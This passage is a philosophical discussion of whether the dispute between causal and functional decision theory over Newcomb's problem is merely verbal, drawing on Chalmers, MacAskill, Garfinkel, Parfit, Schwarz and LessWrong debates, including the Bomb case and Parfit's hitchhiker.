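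The two methods differ over what counts as a remaining disagreement. Yudkowsky's example is a difference in what people expect to see, while Chalmers also allows for disagreements about what people ought to do. A Kantian and a consequentialist could agree on every non-moral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. If they ban "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement, but Chalmers thinks they still have one. He calls a concept "bedrock" if people can have real disputes about it that they cannot restate in more basic terms. He thinks such concepts are rare, and suggests certain moral and epistemic oughts as candidates. This exception matters for Newcomb's problem, because the two camps expect to see the same things.

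### The case for calling it verbal

The person who started the discussion in *Why one-box?* had originally assumed that two-boxing philosophers and one-boxers on LessWrong were using words differently and pursuing different aims. Many one-boxers seemed to think there was more to it than that, so this person wrote an imaginary dialogue and asked them to explain what it was. The dialogue and the replies to it show how much a two-boxer can accept:

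1. Rationality is about winning, and winning means ending up with the most utility.
2. People who take one box end up richer than people who take two.
3. One-boxing is the better agent type.
4. Someone who must submit a program in advance to choose for her should submit one that takes one box.
5. Once the agent is standing in front of the boxes, nothing she does will change what they contain.

A causal theorist can accept the point about programs because the predictor will read the program, so submitting a one-boxing program causes the predictor to fill the box. She will regret that the program later leaves $1,000 behind, but the million more than makes up for it. Most one-boxers accept that the contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses. If both sides accept all five points, the two-boxer's further claim that two-boxing is the rational *decision* starts to look like a claim about how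 to use that word.

The same person supports this with an accounting of the agent's gains. Suppose someone wants to know how much of an agent's money she owes to having blue hair. A natural method is to work out how much money her hair caused her to get. Two-boxers treat her act in the same way. For a predictor who is always right, the method gives these figures:

| Gains credited to | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
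|---|---|---|
| The act | $0 | $1,000 |
| The agent type | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The two-boxer's $1,000 appears in both rows because her type causes her act, which causes her to get the $1,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the agent-type figures become $990,000 and $11,000, but the act figures stay the same. On this account, two-boxers who call Newcomb's problem unfair mean only that the type that does best doesn't choose the act that does best. One-boxers can accept every figure in the table, so the only remaining dispute seems to be over which row measures how good the decision was.

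One participant objected that it is contradictory to say that the best algorithm takes one box while the best decision is to take two. The person who started the discussion replied with a game in which a player picks a colour and then a number from 1 to 4. Picking the number *n* pays $*n*. Red adds nothing, while blue adds $5 but forces the player to take the number 1. The best number is 4, but the best colour is blue, since blue pays $6 in total and red pays at most $4. Recommending both blue and 4 is not contradictory, because they are answers to different questions. However, a player who picks blue never gets to choose a number, whereas someone in front of the boxes does seem to have a choice left to make.

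### Removing the words one at a time

The dispute is not wholly about the word "decision". That word could mean the agent's physical act, which she can perform or not at will, or the output of her algorithm. Both camps agree that physically taking both boxes gains her $1,000 if the contents are held fixed, and that setting her algorithm's output to one box gains her an expected $979,000. An argument about which of these is really her decision would be merely verbal, like the argument about the squirrel. But causal theorists also say "It is rational for her to take both boxes", and functional theorists deny it, though that sentence doesn't contain the word "decision". "Take" might seem ambiguous in the same way, which is why Yudkowsky would ban "act" as well as "decide", but the camps agree on how to tell whether she leaves the room with one box or two.

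Also banning the word "rational" does end the argument for some people. One participant in *Why one-box?* said that on LessWrong a "rational decision" just means whatever one does to win, and the person who started the discussion agreed that a quarrel with someone who uses the phrase that way would be merely semantic. Another participant wanted to ban "optimal" too, arguing that the two sides can only be disagreeing about definitions because they make the same predictions about the world. That argument proves too much, because a Kantian and a consequentialist may also make the same predictions, and their disagreement would then be verbal too.

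In a later exchange on LessWrong, one participant asked others to explain the debate to a foreigner who had never heard the word "rational". Both sides agree that FDT agents make more money in Newcomb's problem, and that CDT agents do better once they have been blackmailed but FDT agents are blackmailed less often, so it is unclear what they still disagree about. Another participant suggested replacing "rational" with "useful". On this view, causal theorists ask which act is most useful in the situation. Functional theorists ask something closer to which decision algorithm is most useful in general, and what it would recommend in the situation. The answers can differ because it can be useful to have an algorithm that sometimes picks acts that are not useful.

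This suggestion is clearer than arguing about "rational", but it doesn't quite remove the dispute. A functional decision theorist need not agree that taking both boxes is the most useful act, because she thinks that if the agent had taken one box, the agent would very probably have found a million dollars in it. The suggestion rules this out by treating usefulness as causal, which is what the camps disagree about. Functional decision theory also isn't just the causal theorist's notion of usefulness applied to algorithms, since an agent who chose her algorithm that way would still defect against her exact copy.

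If we ban "useful" as well, the camps can still disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. We can separate two senses of "would" here too. "Would₁" holds the contents of the boxes fixed, and "would₂" lets the prediction vary with the choice. Both camps can agree that a two-boxer would₁ have been $1,000 poorer if she had taken one box, and that she would₂ very probably have been much richer. They still disagree about which comparison ought to guide her. If this "ought" can't be defined in more basic terms, their disagreement is real. If it only means "would best serve her goals", they have to explain what "best serve" means, which brings them back to the question of what counts as winning.

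Without the word "winning", the camps still agree about the amounts of money in the accounting table, but the question remains whether it counts in favour of an act that the people who do it are rich. One-boxers can't always say yes. *Poor one-boxers* describes an agent who receives an ordinary payment each day and then faces a small version of Newcomb's problem. Today's choice affects tomorrow's payment, but she doesn't care about tomorrow. People who follow evidential decision theory take one box and have $200 to spend on most days, while people who follow CDT take both and have $1,010. If two-boxers point to their wealth, an evidential theorist can reply that she already had her ordinary payment when she chose, so its size has nothing to do with whether today's choice was a good one. Two-boxers say something similar about the million. A functional theorist could probably avoid this embarrassment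 by taking both boxes, since the same algorithm also made yesterday's choice.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz challenges FDT with a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor favours agents who are disposed to take both boxes. FDT agents are one-boxers, so they do worse, and Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original problem. A functional theorist could answer that she would take both boxes and get the million if it depended on what her algorithm returned in this problem, and that she loses only if the predictor is rewarding her for how she would behave in some other problem. A participant in *Why one-box?* makes a similar distinction between problems that can be constructed against any theory, for example by paying a million dollars to anyone who doesn't use that theory, and problems that some theories fail but that cannot be turned against others in the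 same way. Newcomb's problem would be the second kind, since CDT fails it but timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, does not. This may be a good reason to care about who gets rich in Newcomb's problem, but a causal theorist can dispute it, and it is not part of the meaning of "winning".

After all four bans, the camps still disagree about whether an agent should be guided only by what her act causes or also by what is connected to it in other ways. People argue about this by giving reasons, which they wouldn't do if they were only reporting how they use a word. In a comment that another participant attributes to Paul Christiano, he compares Newcomb's problem to playing a prisoner's dilemma against a mirror. Whatever the image does, a player would prefer to defect, yet nobody would defect, so he asks why we should accept the same argument for taking both boxes. A causal theorist can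 answer that her movements cause the image's movements, but Christiano says he knows of no good argument for giving causation this special role. He also explains why people might find CDT intuitive even if it were wrong: in environments like ours, decisions have only causal effects, and CDT is easier to run because it doesn't need a strong model of oneself. Whether or not he is right, this would be an odd thing to say about someone who merely used "decision" in an unfamiliar way.

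### Whether they disagree about the predictor

The camps might also be making different factual assumptions without noticing. A recent post submitted to LessWrong argues that people's answers to Newcomb's problem depend on what sort of thing they take the predictor to be. Suppose the transparent box holds one cent, and we gradually increase the amount to $100,000,000. The post argues that almost anyone will switch at some point from taking one box to taking both. Exactly at that point, a person's choice may depend on a passing distraction or on thermal noise in the brain, which no physical predictor could foresee. According to the post, this reveals a tension in the idea of a near-perfect predictor, and people resolve it in different ways. Two-boxers think of the predictor as an impressive psychologist working by ordinary means, while one-boxers take its record as evidence of something they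 don't yet understand.

If this were right, the dispute would be about a fact, and banning words would have helped to uncover it. It may well be right about some people who take one box but can't say why. But it doesn't fit the dispute between causal and functional theorists, as the post partly concedes. Functional theorists accept that the predictor works by ordinary means, and they take one box even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time. The theorists also need to be undecided at only one known amount, if at all. With a 99% accurate predictor and a million dollars at stake, an FDT agent who values each dollar equally switches to two boxes when the transparent box holds more than $980,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes even if the transparent box holds only a cent, though the two agents can agree about everything the predictor does and how it does it.

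### In front of the boxes

The main objection to calling the dispute verbal is that the camps give different advice to the same person. If an agent facing the boxes knows how the predictor works and wants as much money as possible, a causal theorist tells her to take both boxes, and a functional theorist tells her to take one. Explaining what each adviser means by "decision" doesn't change that advice. By contrast, when the onlookers agree on what "go round" means, nobody has to act differently. A participant in *Why one-box?* makes the same objection, saying that two-boxers think someone who faced an actual Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, and that this is not a claim about semantics.

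In another version of the problem, the predictor offers to spare the life of the agent's daughter instead of paying a million dollars. The participant who proposes this is more certain that taking one box is right than of any decision theory, and thinks any long argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. The two-boxer answers that the daughter dies because of the parent's type when the predictor examined the parent, which the parent can no longer control. Changing the prize doesn't seem to favour either side, since both can give the same answers as before, but it makes it harder to believe that parents who take one box and parents who take two disagree only about a word.

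A practical difference isn't quite enough to show that a dispute is substantive. Chalmers points out that verbal questions can have serious consequences when a law or contract contains the disputed word. If the agent had signed a contract to "make the rational decision", what she had to do might depend on what "rational decision" means. But she has signed no such contract and wants money, and the advisers disagree about what she should do even though they both know this.

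Even if the advisers are answering different questions, as one reply holds, the agent still has two different pieces of advice about which boxes to take. The causal theorist says which act adds more to whatever the agent has coming to her, and the functional theorist says which output does best, so both can be right. Similarly, a cardiologist may say that running is good for your heart and a physiotherapist that it is bad for your knees. They don't contradict each other, but you still have to decide whether to run. You can settle that by asking how much you care about your heart and your knees. The agent cares only about money, so she has no competing goals to weigh and can't choose between the two pieces of advice that way.

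One-boxers often reply that an agent can't be one type and act like another, since nobody can submit one program and run a different one. Most two-boxers would accept this, because they don't claim that anyone can fool the predictor. However, the reply makes the dispute look less verbal. If the agent could be a one-boxing type and still take both boxes, she could follow both camps' advice, and each camp could keep its own meaning of "decision" without conflict. Because she can't, she has to go against one camp's advice.

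The same participants also doubt that an agent controls her act in a way that she doesn't control her type. In one variant, the predictor promises to put the million in the box *after* she takes that box alone. She reasons that the Big Bang has already determined whether the predictor will do this, and that she can't change the Big Bang, so she may as well take both boxes. Almost everyone will think this foolish, including causal theorists. They can say that taking one box causes the predictor to pay her, and that it doesn't matter if her act has causes of its own. This is a good answer, but it again assumes that she should care about what her act causes and not about what merely accompanies it, so the camps would still have the same disagreement if they stopped using the word "control".

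The remaining reply is that the camps have different aims, but an ordinary causal theorist and a functional theorist want the same thing for the agent. A participant in *Why one-box?* notes that a CDT agent who thought she might meet a predictor, and could easily change how she decides, would make herself stop caring which of her gains her acts had caused. If she refused because she could never bear to give up a gain that her act would cause, she would apparently want something other than money, and the dispute would be about values. But an ordinary causal theorist has no reason to refuse, since the change would cause her to be richer.

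Without the word "decision", causal and logical decision theorists may still want different things from a theory. The causal theorist might want to judge acts, and the logical theorist to find out which kind of agent does best. The person who started the discussion was open to the idea that two-boxers are asking the wrong question, but pointed out that this doesn't mean they give the wrong answer. Two theorists who differed only in this way could stop arguing. The one who judges acts could help design one-boxing agents, and the one who designs agents need not advise someone the predictor has already examined. But Yudkowsky and Soares do want to advise that person, as do most causal theorists.

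## Standards for judging acts and procedures for making choices

Moral philosophers separate judging an act from designing an agent by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes an act right or a decision rational, whatever process led to it. A decision procedure is a process or algorithm that an agent follows to make choices. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) illustrates the difference with chess. The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose, so good players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that right acts are those that maximise total wellbeing, and still do more good by almost never lying than by working out the consequences of each lie.

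In an online discussion later that year, the researcher Ben Garfinkel used this distinction to diagnose the argument over decision theory. He introduced three labels:

- R_CDT is a criterion. A decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- P_CDT is a procedure. The agent takes only those acts that are rational under R_CDT.
- R_UDT is a rival criterion, whose name comes from updateless decision theory. An act is rational only if the best procedure would have chosen it, and the best procedure is the one that would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it consistently over her lifetime.

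Every criterion has a matching procedure, which is to do whatever is rational by that criterion. But a procedure need not come from a criterion, since someone could toss a coin for every choice without believing that this makes her choices rational.

Garfinkel thinks that philosophers who defend CDT usually mean R_CDT, and that people on LessWrong usually have P_CDT in mind. To a philosopher, talk of an agent "using" CDT sounds like talk of using deontology, the moral view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. If he is right, one camp asks what makes a decision rational and the other asks which process an agent should follow. Both are real questions, and neither turns on what "decision" means. (Christiano also thinks that the camps mostly differ over which question to ask, though he calls this a semantic disagreement.)

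### Why a causal theorist might not build a causal agent

Building an agent is itself an act, so R_CDT applies to it. A causal theorist who must submit a program to face Newcomb's predictor for her should therefore submit one that takes one box, even though the program's choice to leave $1,000 behind will be irrational by her own standard. She judges both the act of submitting the program and the program's later choice by that same standard.

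The same thing can happen to a single agent over time. Suppose the predictor never errs and has not yet made its forecast, and a surgeon offers the agent an operation that would make her take one box. Under R_CDT she should have the operation, because it would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. But then she will leave the $1,000 behind, which is irrational under R_CDT. Refusing the operation is also irrational under R_CDT, so at least one of her acts will be irrational whatever she does.

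A causal agent can also do badly in cases without a predictor. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden and she will lose 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece leaves her slightly better off, so under R_CDT she should accept every piece. She would then gain 1 unit and lose 10. If she instead followed a rule of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

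The philosophers who invented the puzzle blame Eve's bad outcome on her inability to bind herself to a plan, and they don't think it counts against standard decision theory. Meacham rejects this defence because giving Eve the power to bind herself would give her new options, and so change the problem she faces.

MacAskill suspects that FDT really answers the question about procedures. He collects the passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory achieves more utility, and finds several different measures in them. Some passages compare what the followers of each theory earn, some what an agent would earn on average if she met the same dilemma repeatedly, and some how she would do in worlds other than her own. Most often, he thinks, Yudkowsky and Soares want the theory that would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she ran it. This standard judges acts only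 indirectly, by whether they conform to the best procedure. MacAskill therefore says that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", whose defenders judge acts directly, and he finds it odd to compare them as rivals.

He doesn't think FDT is the best procedure for making choices either. No human brain could carry out its calculations from moment to moment, and people do better with rough rules. The best procedure also depends on the world a person lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, he would want his child to follow a different theory.

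MacAskill prefers a view he calls Global CDT, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, rules, characters and anything else one might assess. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator's character is the right one to have, because other people can often tell what someone is like and will offer a cooperator more chances to cooperate. This gives a causal theorist much of what attracts people to FDT, but not all of it, because under Global CDT the right character for a private encounter with an exact copy that already exists is still a defector's.

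Schwarz draws a similar distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get the most utility over its lifetime. The engineer should consider that some agents face better problems than others, since blackmailers tend to leave alone anyone who is known to refuse. But suppose someone is already facing ruin, can escape it by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing like this will happen to her again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. She can no longer avoid being blackmailed, so he considers it irrelevant that people who refuse rarely are.

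He adds that the engineer might do well with a causal agent who has different desires. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each twin serves 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. Suppose a twin minds her sister's years in prison as much as her own, so that she counts the total:

| | Sister stays silent | Sister confesses |
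|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is never worse and may be better, so a causal agent who cares this much will stay silent. Likewise, a proud agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse blackmail. Schwarz's causal agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem hardly ever comes up. So even someone who cares only about designing agents has to argue for FDT, and can't assume that it wins just because P_CDT loses when selfish agents run it.

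### Self-effacing theories

A criterion is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should not use it as their decision procedure. R_CDT is self-effacing whenever using some other procedure would cause better results, and many of CDT's critics consider this a serious fault. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined the same charge against the older self-interest theory, according to which each person's rational aim is for her own life to go as well as possible for her.

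Parfit gives the example of Kate, who wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She believes that only happiness matters to how well her life goes, yet she often works until she is exhausted and depressed, though she knows this is worse for her. By her own theory, those acts are irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy on the whole. So the theory implies that she should keep the desire that makes her act irrationally. Parfit denies that this makes the theory fail in its own terms, since Kate would be worse off only if she had a disposition that, according to the theory, she should not have. Similarly, if a doctor tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and the patient refuses and dies, the doctor was not wrong. By the theory's standard, people who can't change their dispositions without changing their beliefs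 should believe some other theory, if they can.

Parfit also asks whether a theory could be unacceptable because it tells people to make themselves irrational. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe and hands over the gold. The robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold, because they could report his car. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him irrational. He tells the robber to kill the children because he loves them, and when the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit argues that, on any plausible theory, it was rational to take the drug, but what the man did under its influence was still irrational.

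Parfit uses this example to reject the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive can't be irrational. R_UDT relies on something close to this principle, because it judges an act rational based on the procedure behind it. A defender of R_UDT could answer that the drugged man isn't following a decision procedure at all. This answer is less convincing for Kate, because she knows what she is doing and does it voluntarily. But her case depends on a desire she can't switch off at will, and it doesn't settle what someone should do who is able to take either one box or two.

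Garfinkel thinks self-effacement is only weak evidence against R_CDT. Many people regard utilitarianism as self-effacing, and few philosophers reject it for that reason alone. The comparison helps CDT less than it may seem to, because utilitarians often recommend simple rules on the ground that people calculate slowly and badly. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent who calculates instantly and without mistakes still ends up poorer. Parfit's cases are a better precedent, since neither the robber's victim nor Kate miscalculates.

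Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI and argued the other side of the discussion, thinks the fault is more serious. A utilitarian who adopts rules still treats them as a means to utilitarian ends, but a causal theorist who could rewrite herself should give up P_CDT altogether, and he doubts anyone would have independently proposed the rule she would adopt instead. He asks what it still means to call two-boxing "correct" if a better-prepared version of the same person would have taken one box. Parfit would presumably answer that she was rational to prepare but irrational to take one box. That answer is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who hoped decision theory would give a single answer about how to prepare and how to act.

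### Functional decision theory as a rival standard

Bensinger denies that logical decision theorists are only asking about procedures. He points out that the word "functional" in FDT refers to what an agent's reasoning returns. Two agents can both choose as FDT requires while running quite different computations. Researchers at MIRI do discuss algorithms, but causal theorists have also proposed step-by-step methods of deliberation for cases where the standard formula gave no stable answer, and nobody concluded that those philosophers had changed the subject. Updateless theorists such as Wei Dai also make claims about how human beings should choose. If someone could copy human minds, causal theorists might find themselves in real twin dilemmas, where the two theories would prescribe opposite choices. *Cheating Death in Damascus* supports Bensinger on this point, since it introduces CDT and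 EDT as the leading "theories of rational action" and offers FDT as a better one.

He places FDT in a tradition that Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces back over three decades. Its members want a closer link between being rational and doing well than standard theories provide, and they state that link in different ways:

- David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition.
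- Edward McClennen wanted an account on which rationality is a capacity that helps people and never a liability.
- Meacham proposed that if we expect the followers of one theory to be generally richer than the followers of another, this is a prima facie reason to favour the first theory.
- Greene suggests that once we fix the goals and remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the most rational decision makers are the ones who tend to do best.

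Greene compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist who varies a drug and records what happens to the disease. A decision theorist can vary either the agent's act or the theory the agent follows, and Greene thinks the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about which to vary. He argues that the theory, not the act, is the right thing to vary when we ask whether a choice is rational, because it would be odd if someone's rationality were one more obstacle to getting what she wants. This is a claim about the criterion, and a defender of R_CDT has to deny it.

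R_UDT is not quite FDT, however. If "produce" in Garfinkel's definition means "cause", then R_UDT, like Global CDT, favours defecting against a copy that already exists. (If one designer builds both twins, Garfinkel notes, then even a causal theorist should want them to cooperate.) Schwarz's Procreation case also separates the two theories. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So he should have children under FDT, but not under the causal reading of R_UDT, since his procedure can't affect his father's. Schwarz concludes that in this case followers of FDT have much worse lives than followers of CDT. The example also shows that success-first principles don't automatically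 lead to FDT. One must first decide which outcomes count as produced by a procedure, which again raises the question of logical dependence.

A criterion also has to give a verdict on each act, and MacAskill argues that FDT often gives none, or a surprising one. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. As with the predictor that used eye colour, an FDT agent would take both. Demski suggested accepting this, but MacAskill thinks that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Many cases also lie between a bare statistical link and a predictor that models the agent's reasoning, and at some point between the two, a tiny physical change would switch the rational choice under FDT from two boxes to one.

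MacAskill's deepest worry is that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the machine computes the negative of each sum. If it means the opposite, the two machines do the same thing in different notation. Nothing inside the machines settles which meaning is right. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of FDT, gives an example that helps a little: a person who predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42 depends on the same function as the calculator, though presumably a brain and a chip add in very different ways. So FDT doesn't need the two processes to match, but it still has to answer MacAskill's question of when two outputs count as the same.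 An engineer can tolerate some vagueness here because she can build agents and see what they earn, but it is more troubling in a theory of what makes an act rational.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's main example against FDT is a case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and if the agent takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago forecast the agent's choice. She put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

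As MacAskill tells it, the predictor works by running a simulation of the agent, and a commenter asked what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, there is little conflict. An agent could take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. The simulation would take Left, so the real box would nearly always be empty, and she would pay $100 only in the one case in 10²⁴ where the predictor slipped. Schmied therefore restates the problem so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and needn't use a simulation. Her rule for that situation then leads to these results:

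| Rule on seeing a bomb in Left | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, and she pays nothing | She sees the bomb, takes Left and dies |
| Take Right | She sees the bomb and pays $100 | Left is empty, and she pays nothing |

Let *V* be the loss, in dollars, that she attaches to burning to death. Before the predictor makes the forecast, the expected losses are:

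> Rule of taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *V*
>
> Rule of taking Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

The rule of taking Left is better unless *V* is more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If she values her life at $10 million, the expected cost of the risk is a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar. (If no sum of money could make up for any chance of burning, under FDT she should also take Right.) So under FDT she should take Left even though she can see the bomb. Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100.

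MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. If nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, he says, a similar principle for near-certainty would do as well. Garfinkel relies on a closely related principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it is not rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. R_CDT satisfies this principle, but R_UDT does not. Garfinkel thinks this matters more than the fact that R_CDT is self-effacing, though he says he has only his intuition to support that weighting.

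Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He judges a choice by its expected utility on the prior, the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. On the prior, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who takes Left does better than an agent who takes Right. He thinks complaining about the one case with the bomb is like calling a bet irrational because it happened to lose. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents reliably come to be in it. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so he thinks we may judge the agent's choice by those odds.

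MacAskill objected that judging by the prior gives silly advice. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and prefers hummus. Judged by the prior, avocado is still the better choice. Demski replied that he uses the prior to evaluate a rule that takes account of what she learns. The rule "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado regardless", so she should eat hummus. This approach usually gives the same result as updating on the evidence, but it differs in Bomb because what the agent would do on seeing the bomb affects, or at least correlates with, whether the bomb is there.

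The comparison with the gambler is not entirely fair, because a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, whereas the agent can still pay $100 and live. Demski could say that an agent who would take Right at this point was never going to get the good odds. That is true, but the agent already knows which box has the bomb and is asking what to do now.

Guaranteed Payoffs also has awkward results. Another commenter imagined a good predictor who offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. She gets $2 if she wins and owes $1 if she loses, but the predictor will pay her only if it expects that she would pay if she lost. Once she has lost, she knows what paying will cost and nothing else depends on whether she pays, so Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to keep her dollar. The predictor foresees this and never pays her. An agent who would pay gains an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet, while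 one who follows the principle gains nothing. The principle therefore seems less obvious here than in Bomb, where following it saves the agent's life.

The distinction between criteria and procedures doesn't resolve the dispute. A causal theorist who could choose the agent's rule before the predictor looked would choose a rule of taking Left, for the same reason that she would write a one-boxing program. So the two camps can agree on the best rule to have had, on the odds and on what will happen if the agent takes Left, and still disagree about whether taking Left is rational. R_CDT and R_UDT are both criteria, and when an agent who knows everything relevant takes Left, the act is irrational under R_CDT and rational under R_UDT.

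Schmied offers a compromise: call LDT a theory of commitment. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how an agent can make her future self choose irrationally when that benefits her. An agent who has committed takes the Left box out of something like loyalty to her past self, while admitting that it makes no sense. This keeps FDT's behaviour but uses the word "rational" as its opponents do, much as Parfit would. Schmied doesn't ultimately prefer this framing, and defenders of R_UDT should reject it because they think taking Left is rational.

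### If no criterion is correct

Garfinkel and his critics agree that no criterion can have every feature they would like. If a criterion never requires an agent to make things definitely worse, then in cases like Bomb, a different procedure would have served her better, judged by the odds beforehand. One participant compared this with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no system for combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Nobody concludes from the theorem that there must be one correct voting system that breaks one of the conditions. Perhaps there is no correct criterion of rationality either, and no dispute remains once we know what each criterion achieves.

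Garfinkel prefers to keep the idea of a correct criterion and give up one of the features. By analogy, someone who notices that she thinks a politician is both incompetent and carrying out a brilliant secret plan should drop one of those descriptions but still believe the politician exists. The other participant replied that we have good reason to believe the politician exists, whatever he is like, but it isn't clear that we have any such reason to believe in a correct criterion.

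Their disagreement is about normative realism, the view that there are facts about what people ought to do which don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Bensinger asks what such a fact could consist in here. If two alien species disagree about whether carbon atoms have six protons, we can examine some carbon, and if they disagree about whether pawns can move backwards, we can consult the rules of chess. If they disagree about whether suffering is good in itself, we can at least find out what each species values. He would accept an answer of any of these kinds for "Don't Make Things Worse". But he thinks the principle isn't useful for getting other things people want, and he doubts that people care about it for its own sake enough to outweigh much else. If the principle matters because people care about it for its own sake, the right choice in Bomb could differ from one person to another,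 depending on how much each minds doing something that she knows will hurt her.

Garfinkel denies that any of these distinctions is purely semantic. However, he grants that if normative realism is false, there may be no such thing as the criterion of rightness for decisions, and neither R_CDT nor R_UDT would be correct. The academic question would then have no real answer, but it still wouldn't be a verbal question. Two people who argue about whether Friday or Tuesday is the unluckier day can mean the same thing by "unlucky" and both be wrong because no day is unlucky. Defining their terms wouldn't settle the dispute, because their mistake is believing in unlucky days.

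He thinks that people who want to know which procedure to build into a machine would then have even less reason to read the academic literature. They could still compare procedures without a correct criterion, as long as they said what they wanted the procedures to achieve. The agent in front of the bomb would still have to take one of the boxes, and she could still ask which one she would rather take, given everything she cares about.

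## The argument that the useful question is how to reason

Christiano thinks that people can compare ways of choosing without first settling whether any criterion of rationality is correct. He explained why in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who had asked him why philosophers take so little interest in the newer decision theories. He answered that philosophers and the newer theories' supporters mostly want to know different things. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has suggested elsewhere that the reason may be that nobody has set out these theories as rigorously as CDT and EDT, so it is unclear whether they are real competitors.

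### What Christiano calls semantic

Christiano separates two questions: whether an agent should evaluate her options causally or evidentially, and whether she should first update on what she has seen. The possible answers give four positions:

| | Updates | Doesn't update |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | CDT | Yudkowsky's view |
| Evidential | EDT | UDT, as Christiano understands it |

He doesn't call the choice between causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) semantic. He says that most philosophers favor CDT, though not overwhelmingly, and that reasonable philosophers defend EDT. He guesses that most ordinary people would cooperate with a twin, though not by a large margin. People on LessWrong also disagree, and he thinks nearly everyone is fairly uncertain.

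Christiano takes a different view of updating. When Wiblin asked whether the issue was largely semantic, he answered, "For updatelessness, yeah." Someone who builds AI systems wants to know how a system should choose, and Christiano expects everyone to give much the same answer once that question is precise. Causal theorists wouldn't recommend building a system that uses CDT, because doing so would have bad consequences. He admits that philosophers don't think about this much but doubts that anyone could defend the opposite view for long. The two communities still differ over which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean. He finds this less alarming than a dispute about the facts, since communities that rarely need to talk to each other can use words differently.

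The same reasoning applies to people. Christiano's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The driver is good at reading people, and will take her to town only if he expects her to withdraw money and pay him when they arrive. Once she is standing at the cash machine, she is safe and gains nothing by paying. Suppose that the ride is worth $1,000,000 to her, the fare is $1,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. Before he makes up his mind, her prospects are:

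> Disposed to pay: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = $989,010
>
> Disposed not to pay: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

The traveller is worse off for paying once she reaches the cash machine, though in the desert she benefits greatly from being someone who pays. Christiano says that she would have committed herself to paying, and that people who think a lot about such cases have more chances to reason themselves into doing it. He thinks most causal theorists would agree that if they had the power to stop doing what is right, they should use it to become the kind of person they would want to be. He therefore says, "I don't think it's a question of disagreement about truth." The traveller has to decide how to reason and how to think of what she is doing.

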